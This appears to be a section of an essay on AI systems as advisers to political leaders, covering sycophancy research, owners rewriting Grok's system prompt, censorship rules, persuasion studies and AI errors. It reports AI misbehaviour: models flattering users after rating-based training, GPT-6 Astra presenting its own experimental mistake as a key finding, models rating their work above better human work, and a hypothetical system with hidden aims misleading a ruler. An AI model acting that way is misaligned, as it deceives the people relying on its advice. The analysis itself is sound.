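The clearest advantage of AI advisers is that their advice is easier to check. Prendergast's engineer could move her estimate towards her boss's guess because he had no other way to get the figure. A leader with an AI adviser can ask for an estimate without revealing what he hopes to hear. He can also have two aides ask, one pretending to hope for a high figure and the other for a low one. The gap between the answers will show how much the system's estimates change to match what the user seems to want. This would be hard to do with a minister, who usually knows who is asking and why.

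### How a system learns to flatter

Late in training, a company scores a chatbot's responses and adjusts the system to make high-scoring ones more likely. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores for GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the signal that had limited *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company released the update because people in a small trial liked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

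Users' ratings had much the same effect as the boss's rewards in Prendergast's model, so an AI adviser can become a yes-man even without fear or ambition.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a flattering chatbot rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to make amends than those who talked to a blunter one. They also trusted the chatbot more. In another experiment, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) suggest that flattery has this effect partly because flattering replies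 mention the other person's point of view less often.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports a similar result for political views. Among its 3,285 participants, short conversations with flattering chatbots made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed had the opposite effect. But participants thought the flattering chatbots were unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. A ruler who sincerely wants an impartial adviser could therefore choose one that agrees with him.

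These experiments mainly compared flattering chatbots with blunter ones, so they don't show whether ordinary AI advice is worse than none. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82 per cent predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

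Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose a minister favours a railway that will cost £10 billion, and her AI adviser takes £2 billion off the estimate to please her. If she expects this, she adds the £2 billion back and gets the right figure. If a new version takes off £3 billion, she will still add back only £2 billion, and her estimate will be £1 billion too low. In the experiment, a chatbot told to flatter more narrowed people's disagreements less, but it still did not widen them.

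Participants did not want the extra flattery and rated the more flattering chatbot as less useful. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but their flattering chatbot was about as agreeable as commercial models. People may like roughly the amount of flattery they already get, which would give companies little reason to add or remove any.

The investment results may not apply to rulers, because participants had formed their leanings minutes earlier and lost nothing by changing their minds. Mao at Lushan was more like someone defending their conduct in a real quarrel. A ruler can also mislead himself by asking only for evidence that supports his theory. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) tested the effect of such evidence on 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule. Some received examples chosen to fit their guess, some received examples chosen to challenge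 it, and others had help from an ordinary chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the experiment as evidence that AI may strengthen people's habit of looking for confirmation.

### Owners and governments that change the answers

Stalin had to replace his head of military intelligence to get reports that suited him better, but the owner of an AI model can change its answers by rewriting its *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI did this several times in 2025 with its chatbot, Grok. When a user asked what the greatest threat to Western civilisation was, Grok named misinformation and disinformation. Musk promised to "fix that by morning", WBUR (2025) reports, and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his concerns.

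Grok's instructions in July 2025 were to assume that the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if it could support them, according to Fortune (2025). The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under successive sets of instructions and found that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, so Musk's control was far from complete. The Decoder reports that a version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers.

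The July changes also led Grok to post antisemitic remarks, and xAI withdrew the line about political incorrectness. The company then found that a new version, when asked for its opinion, searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation and its new instruction to rely on independent analysis instead. Later changes brought Grok closer to neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*. In November, however, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed people for manipulating it with their questions.

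Governments also regulate what AI systems produce. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. A 2024 technical standard required developers to reject any source of training text if more than 5 per cent of it was illegal or harmful, and required models to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden test questions. A national standard replaced it in November 2025.

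The 2023 measures do not cover systems that an organisation builds for itself and does not offer to the public. Chinese leaders could therefore use a franker AI adviser than their citizens can, much as they read Xinhua's confidential reports. But a private system built from a public model may have the same gaps.

Donald Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Its main example of bias was diversity, equity and inclusion. In December the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into their contracts. The order covers only government purchases, and companies can partly comply by disclosing a model's instructions, which would help officials notice bias. But the government that buys the models also judges whether they are neutral, so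 a company that wants contracts has a reason to guess which answers officials would like.

### Learning from false data

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), an article in Foreign Affairs, that AI could deepen an autocrat's mistakes. Where citizens hide their opinions and officials falsify figures, a system that learns from the data will reproduce the falsehoods, and the ruler may trust them more because they seem to come from an impartial machine. His actions can then seem to prove the machine right. If it marks a district as disloyal and he sends more police there, they will make more arrests, and the system will count the arrests as proof of disloyalty. The autocrat has silenced the press and the opposition, which might have exposed the error.

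An AI system trained only on China's harvest reports from 1958 would have forecast a huge surplus. If its training data had also included foreign farming textbooks, it could have flagged a rice yield of 450 tonnes per hectare as implausible. Today's language models are trained on text from much of the world, and satellites can measure crops and night-time lights without relying on local officials.

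*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, supports parts of both arguments. Yang studied programs that learn to censor Chinese social media. They performed worse where repression had made people more careful about what they wrote. More data of the same kind did not solve the problem, but text from beyond the censors' reach helped. Outside data should therefore correct errors about harvests more easily than errors about loyalty, because satellites can observe crops but not what frightened people think.

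### Leaders who already consult AI

A few leaders have said publicly that they use AI. Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done and whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics worried about security and his reliance on a machine. His office replied that he did not share sensitive information.

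While he was Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on, according to records New Scientist obtained through a freedom of information request. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet the following January. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

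These cases show that leaders will ask AI for advice, but none shows a leader giving up a favourite policy because of it. Kristersson's question about doing the opposite was a good one because it invited disagreement, while Kyle asked safe questions about how to achieve his aims.

### Persuading people who disagree

AI can change the minds of people who hold firm views. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds. People's belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

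Later work found that AI can also persuade people of falsehoods. In a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as a model arguing against them lowered it. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain in 2025 and found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which chatbots often outperformed human debaters who were paid to persuade. A leader's change of mind after talking to an AI system is therefore weak evidence that the system was right.

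In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people talked to chatbots that argued from a political position. Moderates seemed easier to convince than people with extreme views, some of whom held to their views more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. These findings were exploratory and need to be replicated.

Experience can also make people less willing to listen. *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, found that ordinary people usually gave more weight to a forecast when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. National security professionals largely ignored advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. A head of government is probably more like the professionals. But the advice in the study was only a number, whereas a chatbot can explain its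 reasoning and answer objections.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* argues for building AI systems that can give strategic advice, but concedes that bad major decisions often come from conflicts of interest or ideological stubbornness rather than ignorance. In such cases, someone is often already recommending the right move.

An AI adviser could raise questions that the leader has not asked. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill preferred AI that helps users reflect on their values and consider other people, and rejected both wholly obedient AI and AI that promotes one moral view. One of his reasons was that AI will be advising heads of state. He said that people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because reflection tends to come from dealing with others. A ruler who controls his adviser's design could remove the features that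 encourage reflection, and the rulers who most need them seem the most likely to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that many powerful people would not ask whether their aims were wrong.

### When a leader should not listen

Resisting advice also protects people when the advice is bad. In late 2025, police in England's West Midlands supported a ban on Israeli football fans by citing trouble at an earlier match that Microsoft's Copilot had invented. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first denied that the force had used AI, then corrected himself and retired in January 2026. The police inspectorate found that confirmation bias had affected how the force handled its evidence. Officers were less likely to check a false report that supported what they already wanted to do.

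AI has improved greatly since then. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. He thinks its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts.

AI's judgement on open-ended work is less impressive. In November 2026 Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met that standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

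Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models in the previous round of tests, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their word limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A leader would find such a mistake hard to catch because it was a misinterpretation of real data. In late 2026, the best public models have far more knowledge than any minister, but their judgement on open-ended questions is still worse than a good professional's.

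More capable systems would make fewer mistakes but could be more dangerous if they had aims of their own. Faulty training might give a system such aims, or someone might secretly build them in. The system could give excellent advice for years until the leader stopped checking it, then mislead him about whom to trust or when to attack. Asking a rival company's system would help only if it did not share the same fault. Where possible, it is safer to try advice on a small scale first, as Wan Li did by letting Xiaogang experiment, but a decision to go to war cannot be tested that way.

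### Advisers that rivals could share

Some proposals would make AI advisers trustworthy to several parties. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, imagines governments and the public using systems that rely on the same tested methods of finding out what is true. Rival governments would then know that they were all getting similar advice. If a race to build more powerful AI endangered everyone, each government could see this and expect the others to see it too, which would make an agreement easier. Goldhaber insists that nobody should decide the systems' conclusions in advance, because the systems would then lose the trust that makes them useful.

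He admits that the idea could fail. Advisers might reinforce each user's existing beliefs, and nobody may be able to confirm that their policy advice is wise. AI companies have an interest in playing down the dangers of their products. Many groups will claim that their systems are truthful, but a truthful system may take longer to build than one that is merely clever. If leaders had their own side audit the systems, as Shulman suggests, that would help with hidden loyalties but would not prove that the advice was good.

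AI advisers that many people share would also make it harder for rulers to suppress information. If Stalin had gotten his population figures from an AI system that Soviet citizens and foreign governments could also consult, he could not have hidden them by arresting the statisticians. For that reason, he would probably never have allowed the public or other governments to use it.
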